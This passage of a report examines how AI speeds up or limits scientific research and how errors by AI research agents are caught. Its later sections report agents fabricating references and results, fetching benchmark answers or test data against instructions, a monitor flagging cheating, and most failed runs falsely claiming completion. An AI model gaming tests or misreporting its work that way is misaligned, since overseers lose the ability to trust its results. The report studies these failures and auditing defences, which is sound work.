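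Elsevier's survey had 3,200 respondents, which puts random error under two percentage points, but researchers interested in AI may be more likely to respond. Others may conceal their use. Gusev and Bernal Neira believe that many researchers use the newest models "mostly quietly". National figures are less reliable than the global one, since the sample included only 87 people from the Netherlands.

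### More preprints

A second kind of evidence comes from the text of papers rather than from scientists' own reports. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of language models in three large repositories of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They linked the use of these models to between 36% and 60% more manuscripts. They also found that using them reduced barriers for non-native English speakers, and that users drew on more diverse earlier literature.

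Faster writing alone could explain the growth in manuscripts. With AI, a biologist who has finished three experiments and dreads writing them up in English may post all three papers in the time that one used to take. That is a benefit, though the AI has made no scientific decisions. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that traditional signals of quality, such as complex language, are becoming unreliable. Editors and readers therefore have one fewer quick way to judge which of the additional papers deserve attention.

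Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A scientist with several finished projects has a good reason to start using a writing tool, but would have posted more papers that year anyway. The detection method can add to the problem. Each paper an author posts gives the detector another chance to find machine-written text, so prolific authors are more likely to be classed as users.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examines the use of AI, in a broader sense, across six natural sciences, from biology to geology. The researchers used a language model, BERT, to identify from titles and abstracts which papers applied AI. Scientists who adopted AI produced more papers and gained more visibility, while science as a whole concentrated on fewer topics. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, so the findings mainly concern AI as an instrument,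 such as a program that classifies images of cells.

| Evidence | Sample | How it identifies AI use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier's survey | 3,200 researchers worldwide | Researchers report it | Use that people hide, and how well the AI did |
| Google and MIT's survey | 637 scientists in the US and UK | Scientists report it | Errors in people's estimates of time saved |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Three preprint repositories | Wording of the text | AI that wrote code or analysed data but no prose |
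| *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* | Papers in six natural sciences | Titles and abstracts | AI that helped behind the scenes and that authors did not mention |

Both text-based methods could miss an agent that ran a paper's entire statistical analysis if a person wrote the manuscript and the abstract didn't mention the agent. Yet the first method might well detect AI use that was limited to correcting the English, a far smaller role. Counts of AI-assisted papers are therefore a weak guide to how much of their work scientists delegate to AI.

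### When activity outruns finished work

Activity can also grow much faster than finished work. Suppose a team of programmers uses agents to write three times as much code, but the people who test and approve it can handle only a quarter more. If each release still needs the same amount of code, the team can put out at most a quarter more releases, and the rest of the code waits for review or goes unused.

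The team's logged activity would triple, but the software's users would get at most a quarter more, and possibly less if some of the extra releases contained changes nobody wanted.

Similarly, The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Research could be delayed in the same way, and most figures on AI use in science cover the early part of the process. OpenAI counts agent hours and experiments, and Kusumegi and colleagues count manuscripts. A manuscript is more like a software release than a line of code, since someone considered it finished, but its value still depends on whether other scientists can build on it. A 36% to 60% increase in preprints therefore doesn't imply that scientific knowledge is growing faster by the same amount.

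### The roles now common inside and outside AI companies

Nearly everyone doing AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic now uses AI as a task assistant, and often as a delegate for bounded pieces of work. A researcher there can ask an agent to build an evaluation or find out why a training run failed, let it choose the steps, and get a finished result after intervening once or twice. This meets the second of the three tests for a distinct role, because the agent's choices affect the result. Colleagues can rely on the work without redoing it for some tasks but not others, and neither company has published figures on this. Neither company yet appears to routinely delegate whole studies, from design to conclusions, and people still choose the questions.

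Software developers elsewhere divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so a scientist who understands a problem may be able to delegate more of it than a beginner.

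Scientists outside the AI companies mostly use AI for the lower-level work of searching, summarising and writing. Some, like Gusev and Bernal Neira, already hand far more of their work to AI using only ordinary subscriptions, so access to the models is not what holds most theorists back. The United Kingdom plans to track such changes with a repeated national survey. RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes the first round, which will cover how researchers use AI and what helps or hinders them.

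## Economic arguments about what limits the pace of science

Scientists could hand most of a project to AI and still finish it only about twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten months, six of them at a computer and four in a laboratory. If AI does the computer work ten times faster, those six months shrink to about 18 days, but the project still takes 4.6 months.

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, from a rule about computers with many processors. If AI makes a share s of a project's time k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

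1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 60% of the work (s = 0.6) ten times faster (k = 10), research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/0.46, or about 2.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.4, or 2.5. A system could therefore hold a delegated researcher's role in more than half of the work while few people outside the field would notice the faster pace of discovery.

When AI speeds up one part of a research project, the time saved is limited by the share of the project that part takes up. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

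The speed-up grows quickly if AI also shortens the slow steps. In the ten-month project, doubling the speed of laboratory work would cut the total to 2.6 months, making the project 3.8 times faster. Quadrupling the speed of laboratory work would make the project 6.3 times faster.

AI can also help a group run many projects at once. Each project takes as long as before, but more of them finish each year. How much this helps depends on what fills the four months in the laboratory. If cells are growing in an incubator, a group with enough incubators could run twenty projects side by side. If a scientist has to be at the bench throughout, she can finish at most 2.5 times as many projects as before. Running projects in parallel helps little when each one needs the result of the one before.

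### Where the slow steps are

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer, and asks what would then hold science back. He answers that the limits would be choosing questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He considers the objection that capable agents should make choosing and checking cheaper too, and replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. This reply works well for experiments but less well for choosing questions, which is mostly reasoning.

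Fields with no physical steps offer some evidence. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few links apart. Researchers who work on it keep a table of records for 126 versions of it. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 of the 126 versions. Older entries are incomplete and AI may not have caused the whole surge, but no field that depends on telescopes or particle accelerators seems to have had a similar one.

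Clinical trials are the extreme case. If a drug takes two years to discover and ten to test and approve, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.2 times faster. AI could still help by picking better candidates. If one candidate in ten now succeeds and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though each would take as long as before.

Computing power is AI research's equivalent of laboratory capacity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models. Running AI agents takes up chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

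This limit is not fixed, because the total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But continued growth needs electricity, money and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

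In *Does AI speed up research?*, a blog post written with another research assistant, Iyer argues that research judgement is the weakest link. The post draws on Cunningham and Shetty's work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that cheaply picks every apple up to a certain height and then stops. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but that a second run would not find another week's worth.

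METR tested something similar with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the contestants' 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026 and improved on it only a little. People had already found the easy improvements by then, so poor judgement may not be the only reason. Tests of research judgement itself suggest that agents often can't tell which of their own ideas is best.

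### When review sets the pace

Review becomes the bottleneck when results arrive faster than anyone can check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira reached this point with two people and four subscriptions. Scientists who save time with AI often spend much of that time checking its output. In mathematics, Lean can do part of the checking, but Thang Luong of Google DeepMind still expects "proof indigestion" because people also have to absorb the results.

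Journals were struggling before AI agents arrived. According to Iyer's post, scientists published about 3.4 million papers in 2025, and peer review takes more than 100 days on average. The post also describes a "meltdown cycle" modelled by Bergstrom and Gross, in which extra submissions exhaust reviewers, who then make less accurate decisions, which encourages authors to submit more weak papers. AI tools now offer detailed comments on a paper within 40 minutes for $50. They will relieve the pressure only if they reduce the work of reviewing faster than other tools reduce the work of writing.

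Researchers often read and use preprints long before a journal accepts them, so delays at journals don't necessarily slow science. Peer review limits the pace of discovery mainly where someone needs to trust a result before taking the next step, as a hospital does before it starts a trial.

### Why ideas take ever more effort

Even without a bottleneck at any one step, progress tends to require more and more research. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate at which technology improves is

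L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour, A is the level of technology already reached, λ is how much extra labour helps, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero and L stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. The 2024 essay *A new golden age of discovery* makes the same observation and treats it as a reason for scientists to adopt AI, which could supply the extra effort.

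But a single increase in research labour speeds up growth only temporarily. When λ and β both equal 1, the growth rate is L/A. If AI multiplies research labour by ten, growth is ten times faster at first, then returns to its original rate by the time technology has improved tenfold. The gains remain, but the faster pace lasts only if the supply of AI labour keeps growing.

### How far AI can replace what is scarce

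The economists' models differ mainly in how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research needs equal parts of labour and laboratory capacity, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while laboratory capacity stays the same.

| How well labour replaces laboratory capacity | Research output | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | The average of the two inputs | 50.5 times |
| Fairly well | The square root of their product | 10 times |
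| Poorly | Their harmonic mean | 1.98 times |
| Not at all | The smaller of the two | None |

The third row matches the result of Amdahl's law with s = 0.5 and k = 100. Anyone who applies that law to science as a whole therefore assumes that more thinking is a poor substitute for experiments.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well labour replaces computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Other sciences may belong in different rows, since a theoretical chemist can do much more with extra reasoning than a field ecologist.

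If AI agents can do all research labour, they can replace human researchers completely, and the remaining limits are computing power, data and experiments. If they can do everything except choose between ideas, people become the scarce input. Each additional agent then adds less, because it has to wait for the same few people to decide.

### The case for much faster progress

Some authors expect AI to bring decades of progress within a few years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) discusses two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that hundreds of millions of AI agents will do a decade of research in a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years.

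Liang considers Amodei's forecast compatible with Amdahl's law if about 90% of scientific labour is routine. This holds only for the slow end of the forecast. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, science would speed up at most tenfold, so a century of progress would take ten years. To reduce that to five years, AI would have to take over 95% of the work or also speed up the remaining 10%.

Believers in rapid progress reasonably reply that the formula takes the steps of a project as given. Scientists designed those steps when expert time was expensive. If analysis cost almost nothing, a laboratory could plan each experiment to settle several questions at once, search decades of old data before making a new measurement, and redesign a slow procedure that nobody had found time to improve. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences compares AI to the digital computers that replaced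 rooms full of people calculating rocket trajectories by hand. Computers sped up existing work and also made a new kind of weather forecasting practical, since a forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes a month to calculate.

Prediction can also replace some experiments. Laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, after some fifty years of work, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than a thousand times as many. Biologists still have to make the proteins they want to use, but they can rule out many candidates first. Better suggestions about what to test have a similar effect. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, in which the Stanford scientist Gary Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist suggested three. Two of Co-Scientist's candidates showed a benefit in human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's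 did. If such results proved typical, laboratories would need fewer experiments for each success.

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting, and few fields have a comparable collection. DeBardeleben points out that scientists can trust a simulation only where measurements have confirmed it. Cheap reasoning could therefore make each experiment more valuable without making experiments unnecessary.

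The most far-reaching argument is that AI could improve AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the effective workforce of each leading AI company to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with nearly all of them being AI agents working on better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that AI that can build itself could bring enormous benefits to science and healthcare, but warns that people might lose control of it. If such systems kept improving, today's estimates of what AI can replace would soon be out of date.

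### Whether AI can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close this is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, with no further growth in staff or computing power. For this to happen, each improvement in algorithms has to lead to another at least as large. Their calculation has three parts:

- **From research effort to algorithms.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficient algorithms.
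- **From algorithms to capability.** A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- **From capability to research effort.** This is the part nobody has measured well. To complete the loop, 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, which works out at about 15% for each full point.

As a rough check, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, well below 15%.

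With a loop of that strength, each round of improvement would lead to another a little more than half as large. The rounds would eventually die out, but their total effect would be more than twice that of the first improvement alone.

The gap between 9% and 15% does not establish that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated their gains, so the true figure would be below 9%. But they also list an estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort is still only tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose". The note's two writers, both co-authors of the paper, don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming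 and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. The 9% average includes months when AI was of little use to researchers, so the latest models probably add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time.

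An acceleration could start and then stall. If training a model had two equally expensive parts and agents could improve only one, even making that part free would only halve the total cost. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so progress would stop without more chips.

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. They think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate in the near term. Mathematics and software might then advance quickly while fields with slower and less certain feedback change little.

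### Whether human effort follows the new part of the work

Liang makes a claim that would limit AI in every field: however good agents become, the human effort in a project stays proportional to the part that is truly new. In Liang's model, a project consists of E decisions, and the human effort is

(ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions that the agent can't predict from the information it has, and the other three terms are the effort per decision spent checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better agent makes the bracket smaller, but a project twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

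Liang's simulations produce this pattern, as expected, because they use the same assumptions. Liang acknowledges that the result is "essentially bookkeeping" and says it would not hold if agents could learn during a task or if a machine could check the task's output.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a better test, and they count against the claim in its general form. Anthropic's zeta run began with one short request. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced about 4,000 times as much text, but nothing suggests that people spent 4,000 times as long directing it. Each run produced a claimed new result. Both cases fit one of the exceptions in Liang's model, which allows human effort to stay constant when the goal is fully specified and a machine can verify success, but that exception now covers some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

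The claim is more convincing for the work that follows. Gusev and Bernal Neira would need about twice as long to review twice as many papers. But this effort depends on how much the agents produce, not on how much of it is new, because a reviewer has to read the routine parts too, at least until a machine can reliably check them. People can also stop keeping up, as Anthropic's staff did when they built tools to summarise work they no longer had time to read. Human effort then falls, but people understand less of the work.

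### Evidence that would favour each side

Several measurements could show which limits are real.

| Measurement | Would favour slow progress | Would favour fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Stays near 9% or falls | Stays above 15% for several generations of models |
| Gain from doubling research labour with the same computing power | Little | Almost as much as from doubling both |
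| Repeated agent runs on one algorithm | Each finds much less than the last | Later runs find as much as the first |
| Human hours for each result that others rely on | Fall slowly while backlogs grow | Fall steeply with no rise in errors |
| Experiments needed for each confirmed finding | Stay about the same | Fall several-fold |
| Drugs that succeed in clinical trials | The same share as before | A much larger share |

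AI companies could provide the first two measurements within months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each. The last measurement will take most of a decade, because drugs found with the help of today's models have yet to go through trials. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically several years before anyone can tell whether medical research will too.

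## How AI research goes wrong and how errors are caught

A flawed result does little harm if someone notices the flaw before anyone relies on it. Some errors are easy to notice because a program crashes or a number is impossible. AI agents often make errors that leave no such sign, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss another.

### Invented and miscalculated results

When an agent writing a paper lacks a reference or measurement it needs, its language model may make up a plausible one. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of study-length tasks in computational biology, classifies such fabrication as a separate type of failure, including when it hides an analysis that failed or was never finished.

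Invented references are the easiest fabrications to catch, because a program can look up every title. A real reference that doesn't support the claim it is cited for is harder to catch, and so is a number from an experiment that never took place. Fabrication probably explains only some of the 114 papers that failed Lee and colleagues' honesty condition, since a missing log can make an honest claim untraceable.

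Wrong numbers can also come from real calculations. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested the agent system CMBAgent on 18 astrophysics tasks. When the system had one attempt at a task, its main failure was code that ran without an error message but gave a believable, incorrect result. On longer investigations, it often produced physically inconsistent estimates without detecting the problem.

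### Claims that agents never test

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examined how agents reached their answers. The study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution, and used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, which date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers had each step in an agent's reasoning trace labelled with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and then mapped which steps depended on which.

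In 53% of the traces, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it, and this rose to 63% in tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses. In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result and then didn't use it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

These habits don't always do harm. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine computational work, where they also performed best. Many results there only confirm that a step ran properly. An untested hypothesis may also be a passing idea that never reaches the final answer. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for human scientists, who also drop ideas without testing them. The percentages also depend on labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the study.

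The agents were also inconsistent. On the two hardest kinds of chemistry task, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts. Differences in the software around the model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while differences in the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41%. Newer models might therefore do much better.

### Evidence that does not change the conclusion

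Newer models still have trouble with evidence that contradicts what they expect. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They edited the data behind each question to produce several versions. One preserved the evidence for the correct answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it, so that the data supported a different answer.

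Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data pointed to a different answer, they followed the data in only 61% of runs. Zhang and Li also counted how often an agent got the original question right, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents did all three 41% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which got every original question right, did all three 33% of the time.

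In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark scored the answer as fully correct.

Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data contradicted well-established biology, which a scientist might reasonably have given as a reason to distrust the dataset. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge seems to have overridden it when the genes were named.

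Eighteen questions are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the weakness matters for research because data that contradict the textbook are often the reason to publish. Better models may not fix it, since a model that knows more has more expectations to rely on instead of the evidence. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent on the original questions but had the highest score for following evidence (56%), partly because it often changed its answer without reporting that evidence was missing.

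### Scoring well without doing the work

An agent working towards a score can raise it without doing the research. In Anthropic's work with alignment agents, a monitor flagged about 2.4% of the training methods as cheating.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe two more cases, which they found when comparing AI research systems on predicting how mutations affect proteins. They had to exclude one system, Kosmos, because it had fetched the benchmark's answers and scores from the internet. An earlier run of their own system had also downloaded test data, despite an instruction not to.

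Even rare cheating can do a lot of damage when people keep only the best result. Suppose 2.4% of attempts involve cheating and each of these outscores every honest attempt. If nobody screens the attempts, the best of 150 will involve cheating about 97% of the time.

### False reports of completion

Reading an agent's final message is the quickest way to check whether it has finished, but it is unreliable. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows in August 2026. In one workflow, the agent received 18 microscope images of cells growing back over a gap. It had to measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells had moved, compare two groups statistically, and deliver the code, two tables, two graphs and a report. An agent passed only if it met every requirement.

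The best agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Grok 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, each passed 20 of the 97 tasks. The researchers also analysed the final messages from runs in Claude Code, which they used with ten of the models. Of the 849 such runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete, and only 13 with a message that something was still in progress.

Of the 121 successful runs, about 109 (90%) also ended with a claim of completion. Roughly 750 runs ended with that claim, so only about one in seven of them had passed, compared with about one in eighteen of the runs without it. The claim is therefore some evidence of success, but not nearly enough for anyone to rely on the work.

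Many of these claims were less misleading than one would infer from the 75.5% figure, because a run could fail over a single missing item. In electrochemistry and environmental science, one agent averaged 94.9 out of 100 but passed no tasks. But in 61% of runs that scored below 50, the agent still ended by claiming it had completed the task. The researchers detected the claims by their wording, ran each task only once per agent, and included their own model, Apodex 1.1, in the comparison.

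Error messages were no better as a warning. At least one tool returned an error in 81% of the failed runs and 94% of the successful ones, since a good agent also runs into errors but fixes them. Someone had to inspect the files to find out whether the work was done.

### What human reviewers catch

Journals rely on peer reviewers to find errors, and reviewers miss most of them. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers with nine major errors each. Before any training, they found an average of 2.58, or 29%, and training made little difference. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several controlled trials in which reviewers found between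 a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted.

Those trials used medical manuscripts in the style of human authors. Reviewers could catch more errors in AI papers if they learn which ones to expect, or fewer if polished writing hides the signs of careless work.

AI research does not have to be flawless to be as reliable as what scientists already publish. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large replication projects that reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Another team requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* articles and reproduced the results of 26%. Neither a failed replication nor missing code proves that a result is wrong, but peer review had not guaranteed that others could repeat the work.

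### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 20 are flawed. A reviewer who catches 30% of the flawed results and never rejects a sound one removes 6 and passes the other 94. Of those, 14 are still flawed, or about 15%.

A second reviewer who also catches 30%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, removes about 4 of the remaining 14. That leaves about 10 flawed results among 90.

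Now suppose both reviewers have the same blind spots. Neither can see 12 of the 20 flaws, and each catches three quarters of the other 8. One reviewer still finds 6 flaws, or 30% of the total. That leaves only 2 visible flaws for the second reviewer, who will catch one or both. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots won't uncover the other 12 flaws.

| Reviewers | Flaws left if reviewers are independent | Flaws left if they share blind spots |
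|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 12.0 |

The two cases look the same after one review, so a journal editor or laboratory head who knows only that a reviewer catches 30% of flaws can't tell whether more reviewers would help.

### Why AI reviewers often miss the same errors

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use in large numbers, so it matters a great deal whether their mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

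Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated and converted the average, φ, into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always make the same errors (φ = 1). The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as no more than about 2.6 votes.

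The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items by majority vote, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, compared with an expected fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

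Judging sentences is very different from reviewing research, and newer models might share fewer errors. Some of the sentences were also ambiguous. If models tend to read a phrase differently from most people, this is counted as a shared error even when their reading is defensible. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat approvals from nine models as nine independent opinions.

The instructions reviewers get can matter more than the number of reviewers. Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the runs in which the data had been reversed. With the original answer as a key, the two models scored a run that followed the new data above one that ignored it only about one time in nine. When they were told to judge whether the answer followed from the data, they scored the run that followed it higher more than 70% of the time. A reviewer who already expects a certain conclusion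 may make the same mistake even without an answer key.

AI reviewers seem to be best at checking technical work they can repeat. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. In another study, agents that reviewed student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

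### What records make it possible to check

A reviewer with only the finished paper can't tell whether an experiment took place. With an execution log, a file of the commands that ran and what they returned, the reviewer can check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite work in which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott planted execution failures, and automated verifiers with access to such logs found nearly all of them. The verifiers found fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code.

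A crashed program leaves an error message in the log. But if a paper reports that the analysis excluded patients over 80 and the code excludes those over 70, no message appears, because the code runs with either cutoff. The verifier has to understand both the paper and the code to notice the mismatch. Checking that the code is a sensible way to answer the research question is harder still.

Logs also don't show why an agent believed its conclusion. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that requires an agent to link each change in its beliefs to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that planned its work but didn't follow the protocol ran tests and gathered evidence, but it never wrote down a belief and updated it, so a reviewer would have had trouble telling which results led to which conclusions.

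### How DiscoveryAgent's audit agents work

Queen and colleagues built their research system, DiscoveryAgent, around such records. It works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. A director agent breaks the work into queries and passes them to other agents, which search the literature, write code or analyse data, then each return a report. At the end of the round, the system adds the findings to a running summary, and a scientist can choose, edit or replace the hypothesis for the next round.

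The system saves a checkpoint for every query, with the original request, the report and, where relevant, a copy of the code at that moment. A scientist can go back to any earlier state of the project and continue from there.

Audit agents work outside the research process and can read all of these records. A scientist can ask one where a number came from, why the system dropped a method, or whether a result holds up when the agent reruns the analysis. The researchers found out about the downloaded test data this way, when an audit agent traced suspicious stored predictions to the round in which the download happened. They restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds.

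To measure how well auditing works, Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project to make the results look better. Audit agents running GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the altered claims. They achieved an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1, which combines the share of altered claims they found with the share of flagged claims that had in fact been altered. When the agents had only the written report, their score fell to 0.268.

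The same model did worse on records from other systems, where the evidence was often present but hard to find. In a project by Kosmos, the altered report gave the coverage of one type of measurement as 58.7%, when it was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the error, because the relevant summary referred to another file for the true figure.

These tests measure whether a report agrees with the record behind it. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't measure whether the recorded work is scientifically sound. If an agent uses a bad control group and reports it accurately, the report still agrees with the record.

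### The claim of 14 times more errors

Queen and colleagues also report that scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work manually. In this experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper from DiscoveryAgent. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

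| | Paper and code only | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The figure of 14 is 3.50 divided by 0.25. The four people without audit agents found one inserted error between them, an average of 0.25. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7, and if none, it would have been infinite. The experiment gives good reason to think the audit agents helped, but it can't show by how much.

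The comparison also changed two things at once, because one group had both an AI helper and records that the other group never saw. The inserted errors misrepresented results in the code or the agent's logs, and an audit agent with those logs is good at finding such errors. A fairer test would give the other group the same records and an ordinary coding agent, and would include errors in research design, which no log would reveal.

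"Valid" here means only that a report matched an inserted error. The unmatched reports, 20 from one group and 19 from the other, may include both false alarms and real problems that the researchers hadn't planted. In one case, an audit agent withdrew an accusation after a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it. A reviewer who accepted everything the agent suggested would have reported an error that didn't exist.

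### How reliable each level of role has to be

No single error rate makes an AI system good enough for research. Delegating a piece of work is worthwhile, roughly, when

saving > p × c

where p is the chance that an error gets through all the checks and c is what such an error costs. If people would make the same error just as often, p should include only the extra risk from using the system.

Suppose delegation saves $2,000 per result and, as in the example with one reviewer, 15% of accepted results are flawed. If a flawed result wastes $5,000 of follow-up work, the expected loss is $750 per accepted result, so delegation still saves money. If a flawed result leads to a pointless $1 million trial, the expected loss is $150,000. Delegation then saves money only if fewer than one in 500 accepted results is flawed.

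A task assistant can be useful even with a fairly high error rate, because a person checks the output of each step before using it. If three of the ten papers it finds are irrelevant, the researcher loses a few minutes. The assistant's errors matter more when checking would take as long as doing the task, or when the person stops checking carefully after a long run of correct answers.

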